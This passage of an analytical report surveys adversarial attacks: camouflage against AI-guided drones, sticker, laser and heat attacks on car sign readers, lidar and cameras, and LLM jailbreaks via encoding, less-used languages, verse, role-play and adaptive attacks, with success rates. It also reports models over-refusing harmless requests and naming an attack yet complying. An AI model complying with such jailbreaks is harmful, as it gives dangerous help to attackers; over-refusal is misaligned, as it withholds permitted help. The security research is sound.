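Analysts disagree about whether AI makes decoys more or less useful. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that weapons with automatic recognition are one reason to field large numbers of medium-quality decoys. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that recognition software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, provided developers keep supplying it with new data. Both could be right if each new decoy works until the software is next updated.

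### Jamming, and why drones have AI at all

Drone makers added AI largely because most drones depend on radio links or satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam or spoof. According to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, the Institute for the Study of War found that 45% of Russian drones were lost to such electronic warfare over one two-month period. These attacks act on receivers and radio links, and there is no sign that they deceived an AI classifier. There seems to be no public field case of false navigation signals fooling a drone's image recognition.

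Many drones described as AI-guided use AI only to follow a target the pilot has chosen. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* explains that the drone locks on to the target's image and keeps flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. If the target is a decoy, the pilot was the one deceived. To deceive the AI itself, an opponent has to break the lock or defeat a more advanced drone that searches for targets on its own.

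Target locks can also fail without enemy interference. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locks on to an armoured vehicle, then turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The AI's role is fairly clear, but nothing suggests that anyone deceived it. The same failure could happen near a camouflaged truck, and the crew would probably credit the camouflage.

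### Camouflage against AI-guided drones

The most direct field evidence comes from Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. In a story that Air Force Times ran in 2026, he said that "automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets" because "they are all still camouflaged". Matviyuk uses these systems in combat and refers explicitly to the AI's role, but his figure is one manufacturer's rough estimate, with no count of attempts and no comparison with uncamouflaged targets under the same conditions. He said automatic targeting works better in large offensives, where targets are in the open. A human operator at Aero Center still orders every strike.

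This estimate doesn't necessarily contradict CSIS, because software could find more camouflaged vehicles than a tired soldier does and still miss over half of them. On the Russian side, Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* (2026) ("The effect of AI drones on camouflage in the war zone assessed") repeats a Telegram channel's claim that Russian AI drones can find vehicles even under trees. The claim comes from one side in the war and has no figures to support it.

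Some camouflage seems to be aimed specifically at software. In August 2023 Russia began covering parked bombers with old tyres, and observers guessed that the aim was to confuse missiles and drones that match targets against stored images. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then US Central Command's chief technology officer, said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (quoted in Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). Moore's remark is good evidence that tyres can affect image recognition, but it doesn't show that a Ukrainian weapon ever missed a bomber because of them.

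In late May 2026, photographs appeared showing Russian military trucks painted with white stripes or swirls. Ukraine had stepped up its attacks on supply routes far behind the front, partly with the American-made Hornet, a drone that uses AI to help find and hit targets. The paint resembles the "dazzle" camouflage that Britain gave its ships in the First World War to make their course and speed harder to judge. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told reporters that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution" for an AI classifier, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026).

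Recognition software learns from pictures of Russian vehicles, including their usual colours and markings, as Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explained in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. Like the Marines, Russia knows roughly what the training data contains because it was the subject of the pictures, and it can change its appearance afterwards. It would not have needed a leak or a published limit to think of painting stripes on its trucks.

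It is not known whether the paint works. According to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana, one of the Russian bloggers who publicised the paint thought it unlikely to have any effect on modern algorithms. In the same article, Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, pointed out that many Ukrainian drones also carry thermal cameras, against which the stripes would offer very little protection. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* reports that a Ukrainian drone commander, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, promised to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as", but he had reason to say so whether or not the paint worked. RAND's desert test gives another reason for doubt, since printed patterns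 stopped working above about 100 feet, although the stripes cover a whole truck.

The AI's role in these attacks is also only partly known. Euromaidan Press reports that onboard software in the Hornet may pick out possible targets, which an operator then confirms or changes. Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology platform, says a human always authorises the strike. In Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) ("The myth of 'smart AI' in Ukraine's Hornet drone dispelled"), a Russian drone designer says the Hornet runs on preset navigation and recognition algorithms, not smart AI. This uncertainty matters less for camouflage than it seems, because any recognition method depends on some model of what a truck looks like.

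The operator matters more, because a person watching the video can spot a striped truck more easily than a green one. Newdick therefore suggests that Russia mainly hopes to avoid detection while a drone is searching on its own, before any human looks. The stripes are most likely to help where jamming has cut off the operator, who could otherwise catch the software's mistake. Jamming is also the strongest military argument for autonomy, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in a 2026 policy paper.

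Even if the stripes work, Humphreys expects any particular paint job to have "a brief shelf life", because developers can retrain a classifier on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. Newdick notes that they could also train drones to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Russia can then change the pattern, and some of the trucks already had swirls when the first pictures appeared. Repainting a truck is probably cheaper than collecting thousands of pictures of it, which would give Russia an advantage for as long as new patterns keep working.

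Retraining can also put civilians at risk. Marijan warned in the Modern Ghana reprint that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may start flagging things that merely resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

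## What does the record on cars show?

Cars are easier to study than weapons because researchers can rent the same models that customers drive. One team tried published attacks on the sign readers of four production cars. Nearly all the attacks failed, but two worked every time on one of the cars. Other researchers have deceived the lidar, stereo cameras and thermal cameras that automated vehicles use, but only on standalone sensors and test vehicles. No such attack is publicly known to have caused a crash on an open road.

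### Thirty combinations, two successes

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen and software that reads road signs and displays them to the driver. Attackers usually target this software with printed stickers or posters. A hiding attack makes it miss a real sign, while a fake-sign attack, a form of spoofing, makes it register a sign that isn't there.

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics firm Harman ran an early test on a real car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes how they altered speed-limit signs so that the car's commercial sign reader consistently misread them as the car drove past. They called this the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier. They had developed the signs on their own models and at first expected fewer than 5% to work on the car.

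Most later work was done in the laboratory. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found only two papers that had tested attacks for hiding or faking signs on a commercial car. Each tested a single car model, and one didn't identify it.

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 or 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One read stop signs, two read speed limits and one read both, giving the team five functions to attack. They chose three hiding attacks that had already carried over between laboratory models in physical tests, and rebuilt each one using two publicly available stand-in models. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

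In 28 of the 30 cases, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. In the other two, the attack worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both successful attacks targeted the same car's stop-sign function, and neither could hide a speed-limit sign from that car.

An attack's success rate in the laboratory poorly predicted how it did on the cars. The attack with the highest laboratory rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car with it. An attack with a laboratory rate of 18.9% was one of the two that worked every time. The low average should also give little reassurance to owners of the vulnerable car, because an opponent who can choose the car and the attack would choose a combination that works.

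Three runs are too few to show that an attack never works, because one that succeeds 30% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing all three. Wang and colleagues explain that many more runs would have taken so long that the daylight would have changed. They also judged success by whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it, so the test doesn't show how a self-driving car would have behaved.

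They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That is too generous. The figure counts every car sold by five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four. (They listed a fifth to avoid identifying the vulnerable car.)

### What the cars remember

Wang and colleagues think the attacks failed partly because the cars keep detected signs in memory. In a separate test, they parked each car, placed an ordinary sign in its view for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time and cleared it only after passing its position. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within about three seconds.

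A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could register the sign, because a single failure puts the sign in memory. If p₁ is the attack's chance of success at the first moment, p₂ at the second and so on, and the moments are independent, its overall chance is:

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each of 20 moments therefore succeeds overall only about 12% of the time. Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs, because one success is enough to put the fake in memory. The overall chance is then:

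1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A fake that works only 10% of the time at each of 20 moments succeeds overall about 88% of the time.

Successive views of a sign aren't really independent, just as the video frames in RAND's desert test weren't. If the views were perfectly correlated, the hiding attack's rate would stay at 90%. The rate against a real car is presumably between that and the figure that assumes independence.

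Laboratory studies usually average an attack's success over video frames, which can be very misleading for a car that remembers the signs it has detected. Suppose an attack always fails during the first half of the car's approach to a sign and always works during the second. It scores 50% on the usual measure, but it would never hide a real sign from the car and would always make the car detect a fake one.

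Wang and colleagues rescored the three hiding attacks on six laboratory models, first with the usual average and then allowing for memory.

| Hiding attack | Original paper | Six laboratory models, usual average | Six laboratory models, with memory | Production cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 combinations |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 combinations |
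| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 combinations |
| Average | 51.6% | 39.1% | 12.6% | 6.67% |

The largest drop, from 39% to 13%, comes from allowing for memory. The laboratory scores cover only stop signs, and attacks on stop signs succeeded against the production cars in 2 of 12 combinations, or 17%. That is close to the 13% that the laboratory models predict, though 12 combinations are too few for the match to be strong evidence.

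The results for individual cars fit the explanation less well. The one car without this kind of memory also resisted every attack, while the car that two attacks fooled does remember signs. Something else must have protected the car without memory, perhaps software that was too different from the stand-in models. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential factor, and they couldn't inspect the makers' software to test other explanations. They could rule out stored maps as the reason the attacks failed, because they had just put up the signs on the roof of a car park and no map included them.

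The team drove at 5 mph for safety, which may also have made the cars look better at resisting attacks. At that speed, a car takes about 20 seconds to cover the last 45 metres before a sign. At 30 mph it takes a little over 3 seconds. Suppose a car gets one chance per second to register the sign, and an attack works 90% of the time at each chance. The attack would then work at every chance about 12% of the time at 5 mph, but about 73% of the time at 30 mph. Real cars may get more chances at both speeds, since one second was the shortest display the team tried. Even so, the cars' good record at 5 mph is weak evidence about how they would do at ordinary speeds.

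### How long does this protection last?

The researchers who invented these attacks didn't know how the cars' software worked, which helped protect the cars. But knowing a sign reader's parameters might not have helped them much. When Wang and colleagues tested the attacks with full knowledge of a laboratory model and allowed for memory, the average success rate was 19%, compared with 13% for attacks on unfamiliar models. Two of the three attacks did worse with full knowledge. The comparison is rough because the models differed.

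The more useful fact the inventors lacked was probably that cars keep signs in memory. They had aimed for high average success over all frames, but on a car with memory the attack's worst moment decides the outcome, so an attacker who knew this would design the attack differently.

Carmakers could hardly have kept this fact secret. Wang and colleagues discovered it using ordinary signs and borrowed or rented cars, then published it with formulas for scoring attacks correctly. No public study seems to have since tried a hiding attack designed around memory on production cars, so it is unclear how much protection remains. Some should last, because succeeding at every moment is harder than succeeding on average, even for an attacker who knows this is required.

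Memory gives no such protection against fake signs. Wang and colleagues compared a hiding attack and a fake-sign attack from the same earlier paper. On unfamiliar laboratory models with memory, the hiding attack succeeded 12% of the time and the fake-sign attack 64%.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer fake-sign attack that did better still on real cars. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against the commercial sign readers of two leading car brands, although the researchers had developed it on other models, without access to the cars' software. In a simulated driving system, it caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the older attacks they compared it with never did.

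The 97% and 6.67% figures aren't directly comparable, because planting a sign is a different task from hiding one and Ma and colleagues used a new method. But anyone who took 6.67% as a general measure of how well production cars resist altered signs would have been badly wrong little more than a year later.

### Newer lidar blocks some attacks

Lidar works by timing the echoes of its own laser pulses, so an attacker can interfere with it by shining a laser at the sensor. The attacker's laser can create false echoes, which make the sensor register an object that isn't there, or drown out the real echoes, so that the sensor misses an object.

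Newer lidars have two features that make spoofing harder. Randomized timing varies when the sensor fires, so an attacker can't predict when a false echo should arrive. Pulse fingerprinting gives the sensor's pulses a signature, and the sensor rejects light without it. Manufacturers added both to stop lidars from interfering with one another, so any protection against attackers is a by-product.

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine popular lidars. Earlier research had focused on one older model, and its assumptions about what an attacker could do were false for the other eight. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, the newer sensors effectively deterred attacks that create fake objects, but a laser attack that hides real objects worked on both old and new sensors. However, fingerprinting considerably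 limited that attack.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that largely overcame fingerprinting as well. On two commercial sensors with fingerprinting, the earlier hiding attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the targeted part of the lidar's picture. The team then adapted the attack to when each sensor scans each direction. The new version removed 96% of the points on one sensor and all of them on the other.

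Knowing the design therefore helped attackers far more here than in RAND's image experiment, where a complete leak added only ten percentage points. But RAND's attacker learned a model's internals, while Sato and colleagues exploited the schedule on which a defence operates. Their two studies were about two years apart, which gives a rough idea, from only one case, of how long a defence can last against a skilled team that keeps working on it.

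The team also tested the attacks on a moving car with a lidar on its roof. A person stood beside a private test road while the car approached at up to 60 km/h, and the attack began when the car was about 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the earlier attack hid the pedestrian from a newer sensor without fingerprinting at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at that speed.

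The adaptive attack worked less well at close range. Against a sensor with fingerprinting, it hid the pedestrian every time at distances over 40 metres when the car was driving at 60 km/h. Between 20 and 30 metres, its success rate fell to 50%. The detection software missed the pedestrian about half the time at that range even without an attack, so the attack may have had no effect there.

These tests measured only what the lidar and its software detected. To see how a self-driving vehicle would react, Sato and colleagues used a development vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one test it failed to detect an inflatable mock car and drove into it at about 5 km/h. In another it stopped for a wall that didn't exist. However, the vehicle carried an older lidar with a predictable scan, so the study didn't test a newer sensor on a self-driving vehicle. The team notes that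 robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures. Before publishing, the team informed companies that use lidar in highly automated cars.

Two 2026 papers support the distinction between attacks that create fake objects and attacks that hide real ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* describes an attack that uses false lidar points to make a vehicle misjudge its own position. The attack relies on knowing the sensor's scan pattern, and the paper recommends randomized timing as an effective defence. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* cites evidence that neither randomized timing nor fingerprinting is enough to stop hiding attacks from making a lidar miss pedestrians.

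A more complicated fingerprint takes more laser power, which can endanger people's eyes, so one alternative is to make the sensor less predictable. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip that chooses new random parameters for every laser shot. Its designers assume that an attacker may know how the defence is built but can't predict these choices. If they are right, learning the design helps an attacker little, whereas knowing the scan schedule was enough to defeat fingerprinting on the sensors that Sato and colleagues tested.

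### Stereo and thermal cameras

A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing pictures from two lenses. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found a way to make the software match the wrong parts of the two pictures. On one commercial camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. Twenty metres equals the braking distance at 60 km/h in the lidar test.

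The researchers tested the attack on two commercial cameras and several depth-estimation programs, including one that combines stereo vision with lidar. In a driving test, a brief attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. The tests at speeds up to 40 km/h took place in a simulator. None of the targets was a production car's own driving system, although the team used a real vehicle at a closed test site, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

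Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the university that such errors "can also happen naturally". Ordinary scenery can confuse a stereo camera in the same way, so carmakers have a reason to fix the weakness even if they doubt anyone will attack it. The existing defences the team tried did not work, so it developed its own.

Thermal cameras detect heat and are most useful at night or in fog, when ordinary cameras work poorly. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied three commercial models, using detection software they had adapted for thermal images. In controlled driving tests at up to 40 km/h, heat sources made the software miss pedestrians up to 100% of the time and detect false obstacles up to 91% of the time. Some false obstacles remained for minutes after the attack ended.

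The tests used commercial sensors with research software, and all the heat sources were within five metres of the camera. It is unclear how well the attacks would work from farther away or against a production car. The team also developed countermeasures. In one test, heat cut a standard measure of pedestrian-detection accuracy by 50%, and a countermeasure reduced that loss to 4%.

The researchers in this study assume that an attacker would use online manuals and data sheets to learn how a camera processes images, then experiment on a similar camera. This is the closest the car research comes to an attack planned from a maker's own publications. But the documents describe a camera's design rather than its tested limits, and no attacker is known to have used them this way.

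A complete car might withstand attacks better than a single sensor. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research in which attacks made a detector miss its target over 70% of the time but could still have no effect on a full driving system. A later part of the system, such as tracking, can make up for a missed detection.

Combining sensors helps less when one sensor is working almost alone. Aaryan and Zhou (2026), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, warn that if a car relies on its thermal camera when its ordinary camera sees poorly, deceiving the thermal camera may be enough to deceive the car. A manufacturer could remove the thermal camera, but the car would then work in fewer conditions at night. Aaryan and Zhou list testing on real automotive systems as an open problem.

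### Were the systems outside their tested limits?

None of these studies compares its attack with a carmaker's list of test conditions, so it is uncertain whether the systems were operating outside the conditions they were validated for. The answer also seems to differ between attacks.

In the sign test, the cars drove slowly on sunny afternoons past signs that the team had placed according to US traffic rules. Almost any operational design domain (ODD) would include those conditions, so the attack took place within the cars' design limits unless the maker had specified undamaged signs.

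The thermal study has the clearest example of a system operating outside the conditions its designers assumed. Automotive thermal cameras recalibrate themselves every few minutes, and the calibration software assumes that the scene keeps changing. This assumption is reasonable for a moving car but can fail when the car is standing still, even when the road, weather and speed are all within the ODD. As with the hot day in the takeoff example, a list of driving conditions could easily leave out the relevant factor, which here is whether the scene is changing.

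Lidar makers designed randomized timing and fingerprinting to deal with stray pulses from other sensors. A maker's accurate report that its lidar works well among many others would therefore be weak evidence that it can withstand someone deliberately aiming a laser at it. With stereo cameras, the error an attacker causes could also occur naturally in ordinary driving, so a maker that never tested for it has a gap in its testing of normal operating conditions.

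A published ODD would therefore have been little help in planning most of these attacks, because the researchers mostly did not change the road, weather or speed. They used knowledge of the system's design instead, such as when a lidar scans or how a thermal camera calibrates itself.

### Has an attack like this caused a crash?

The only physical collision in these studies was the staged one with the inflatable car. No crash on public roads is known to have resulted from these attacks. That is somewhat better evidence than the lack of documented cases of opponents exploiting published limits, because some of these attacks would leave traces. An altered sign stays by the road until someone removes it, and Sato and colleagues say their hiding attacks produce a distinctive pattern in the lidar's data. An investigator would still have to look for that pattern, and crash reporting rules affect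 how much the public hears. A false obstacle on a thermal camera would be harder to trace, since it can appear minutes after the heat source has gone.

The lack of crashes may also reflect attackers' motives more than the cars' defences. The lidar attack required expensive equipment and a skilled team. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can take the sign down, which also works on human drivers, and people have deliberately stopped robotaxis by much simpler means than a laser.

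## Do jailbreaks work by reaching contexts that safety testing missed?

Some jailbreaks probably do. Language models have refused harmful requests in plain English and then answered the same requests in Zulu, verse or encoded text. But published experiments rarely show that the unfamiliar context caused the failure, and other jailbreaks work in contexts that testers know well. The best-defended models have become much harder to break, although experts were still breaking them in 2026.

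### Two explanations from 2023

A developer first trains a language model on a wide range of text, then trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways in which the refusals can fail. In mismatched generalization, the model can understand a request in a context that its safety training didn't cover, so it hasn't learned to refuse the request in that form. In competing objectives, the context may be familiar, but the attacker words the request so that refusing conflicts with something else the model learned to do, such as following instructions.

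Only mismatched generalization takes a model outside the conditions it was tested in. Competing objectives is closer to the altered road sign on a clear day, where the attack works within tested conditions. A developer can address mismatched generalization by extending safety training to more contexts, but Wei and colleagues argue that competing objectives probably comes from what the training rewards, in which case more data won't remove it.

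"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested 30 ways of posing harmful requests, including leaving them unaltered, on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 32 requests were taken or closely adapted from the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one unaltered request and Claude to none. When the requests were encoded, the rates rose to 34% for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read the encoding, and 91% of its answers were too confused to classify. Mismatched generalization predicts this pattern, in which the weakness appears only in models capable enough to understand the request.

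However, the encoded-text attack also had the model encode its answer. When the researchers encoded only the request, the attack succeeded 9% of the time against GPT-4 and never against Claude. Wei and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the way an answer begins affects whether the model goes on to refuse. They explain one of their attacks based on competing objectives the same way. The encoded-text attack is the standard example of an unfamiliar context, but much of its success seems to come from something other than unfamiliarity.

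The test of competing objectives had a cleaner control. When one attack added instructions that discouraged refusing, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to eight of 32 requests (25%). The rate fell to zero when the researchers kept the format but reversed the instructions. Both versions looked about equally unusual, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the difference, though the sample is small.

Attackers can use both weaknesses at once. The strongest combination worked on 94% of the requests for GPT-4, and every request succeeded with at least one of the attacks on both GPT-4 and Claude. Wei and colleagues acknowledged they could confirm their explanations only indirectly, because the developers kept model details private. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called these explanations a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons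 for such failures as insufficiently understood.

This explanation also risks being circular. Outsiders can't see which contexts a model's safety training covered, so they tend to infer a gap from the failure itself, and almost any successful jailbreak can be described afterwards as reaching an untested context. A convincing experiment would need to show that the model refuses the same request in a familiar form and can handle harmless requests in the unfamiliar form, with nothing else about the input changed.

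### Less-used languages

The 2023 tests of GPT-4 in less-used languages meet the first of these conditions. Yong and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in languages with less text online. An attacker who could choose among four little-used languages succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 22% for a middle group and 11% for widely used languages. Attacks also succeeded less often in languages that GPT-4 handled poorly. In Hmong and Guarani, about two-thirds of its answers were nonsense or off topic, and only 29% and 16%, respectively, were harmful.

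This pattern fits mismatched generalization well. But Yong and colleagues said they had shown only how the attack worked, not why. They also used machine translation, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an unfamiliar language from the effect of clumsy wording.

Later work suggests that the wording matters a good deal. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in 18 languages, using 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request of the same structure and length. On one model, Meta's Llama, the success rate rose from about 8% in the most widely used languages to over 70% in the less-used ones. On another, extra rounds of machine translation raised the success rate in a single language from 14% to 51%. The language stayed the same, so something else about the text must have caused the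 rise. The extra rounds could also have changed what some requests meant.

Unfamiliar forms of a request sometimes made a model safer. When Ifebi and colleagues rewrote translated requests phonetically in a different alphabet, the jailbreak success rate on one model ranged from 98% in one language to zero in another. If unfamiliarity alone explained why jailbreaks work, there should have been no language in which the model refused every rewritten request.

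Their most useful evidence comes from simple classifiers they trained on each model's internal activity. In most languages, the classifiers could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but in many less-used languages the activity that normally leads to refusal was too weak to trigger it. This is close to a direct observation of mismatched generalization, because the ability to recognise harm seems to have carried over to these languages while the refusal did not. However, the twins differ in their harmful phrases, so the classifiers may have picked up individual words that the model itself made little use of.

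The very high success rates in the least-used languages are less trustworthy. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than chance in the later stages of processing, so the models may not have understood the requests. The scoring also counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, after filtering out obviously broken text, whereas Yong and colleagues had put muddled answers in a separate category.

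*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of language and setting separately. Researchers from the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute gave 14 models 1,235 harmful tasks in English and Korean. They wrote 496 of the tasks and took the rest from an earlier test called FORTRESS. For tasks tied to a particular place, they also swapped American institutions and places for Korean ones. Switching to Korean lowered the average harm score by about 10 points out of 100, and the Korean setting lowered it by about 4. The researchers had instead expected the Korean setting to get past safeguards built around Western examples.

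One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues had refined their attacks on US-centred models, and translation spoiled some of the wording. To check, they made the requests without the jailbreak tactics. The five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 percentage points on average, but the five general-purpose open-weight models complied more often, by 6 points.

Models were safer in Korean than in English partly because they were more cautious overall. They also refused harmless requests more often, in some cases about twice as often. Korean is a widely written language, so these results are weak evidence about how models behave in Zulu.

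Some newer models don't show the gap that researchers found in 2023, and others show the reverse. Lee and colleagues cite another study in which some leading models gave harmful answers more often in English than in less-used languages. That study attributes part of the reversal to weaker models' limited abilities, so safety training doesn't fully explain it.

Open-weight models vary widely in how often they comply with translated harmful requests, according to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026). In Albanian, these requests succeeded 0.3% of the time against a Qwen model and 25.8% of the time against an Olmo model. In Chinese, the rates were 0.4% and 3%. The Olmo model also complied more often in Bengali (25.1%) than in Amharic (7.8%), even though Amharic probably has less text online, so the amount of text in a language does not reliably predict how vulnerable a model is in it.

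If mismatched generalization is the cause, the gap should close after publication once developers add the missing languages to their safety training. But it would also close if newer models had become better at refusing in general. Developers could settle this by saying which languages they added and when.

### Requests written as verse

The largest recent study of style is Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues' *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered 25 models from nine developers. The team had a language model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, and the average rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 43%. Twenty poems written by hand succeeded 62% of the time.

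The prose versions properly control for subject matter, because the models received the same 1,200 requests in prose and in verse. But rewriting the requests as verse also added metaphor and imagery, which can obscure what a request is for. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate the feature responsible. Plainly worded verse and metaphorical prose would have been useful comparisons.

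Verse also may not be an unfamiliar context, since models learn from text that includes a lot of poetry and users often ask for poems. It falls outside the tested limits only if safety training contained little of it, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check.

The results varied widely between developers. Rewriting the requests as verse raised the average rate from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models and from 9% to 66% for Google's, but only from 2% to 9% for OpenAI's and from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models on harmful requests in verse. If they didn't, their models' refusals carried over fairly well to a style outside the tested range.

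Within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, smaller models were less vulnerable to verse requests. The full model gave harmful answers to 6.1% of them, the mini version to 3.7% and the nano version to 1.5%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to interpret the request in a poem, which would fit mismatched generalization, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with encoded text does. They also suggest that small models may refuse inputs that look odd. Testing harmless requests in verse would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that can't interpret poems should answer those poorly too.

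### Failures in familiar contexts

The clearest evidence that not all jailbreaks are gaps in test coverage comes from a 2023 study by Yong and colleagues, who tried several older attacks on a version of GPT-4 from that June. Encoded text worked on only one request in 520. A role-play prompt worked on 56%, even though it was the most popular entry on a public website for sharing jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues, using different requests, had earlier measured 34% for encoded text and 75% for the same role-play prompt. OpenAI seems to have blocked the unusual encoded inputs but not the well-known role-play prompt.

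Claude v1.3 refused every request under that role-play prompt, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role-play. The training seems to have gone too far, because Claude also refused a harmless request in the same format. The training didn't protect Claude from the other attacks.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100 for resistance to known jailbreaks, to requests written in cipher, and to an adaptive attack that revises its wording based on the model's answers.

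| Model | Known jailbreaks | Cipher | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 64.9 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |

Ciphers were once the standard example of an unfamiliar context, and every model in the table except GPT-4o now resists them almost completely. Yet Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 still did badly against an attacker who could adapt. A developer can evidently address every unfamiliar context on a list and still have a vulnerable model. But this doesn't refute mismatched generalization, because an adaptive attacker may succeed by finding contexts that were never on the list.

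Some developers also leave well-known weaknesses open. The non-profit FAR.AI compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). Its toolkit automatically recombined common jailbreak techniques to look for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found hundreds that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none that worked on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

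FAR.AI says every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence, so the industry as a whole had not missed these contexts. An individual developer may still have failed to test them, or tested them and released the model anyway. The leaderboard can't show which happened, and the difference doesn't matter to an attacker.

Models also sometimes identify an attack and comply anyway. Lee and colleagues looked at cases in which a model responded safely to one version of a task and unsafely to another. In about a third of the cases where they could read the model's written reasoning, the model named the attacker's tactic and then gave a harmful answer. Competing objectives could explain this, since the model had recognised the situation. But Ifebi and colleagues found much the same combination in less-used languages, where internal signs of harm did not lead to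 refusal. Either explanation could therefore account for recognition without refusal, and some jailbreaks may involve both.

### How long do strong safeguards take to break?

The best public figures come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose specialists try to break models before and after release. AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

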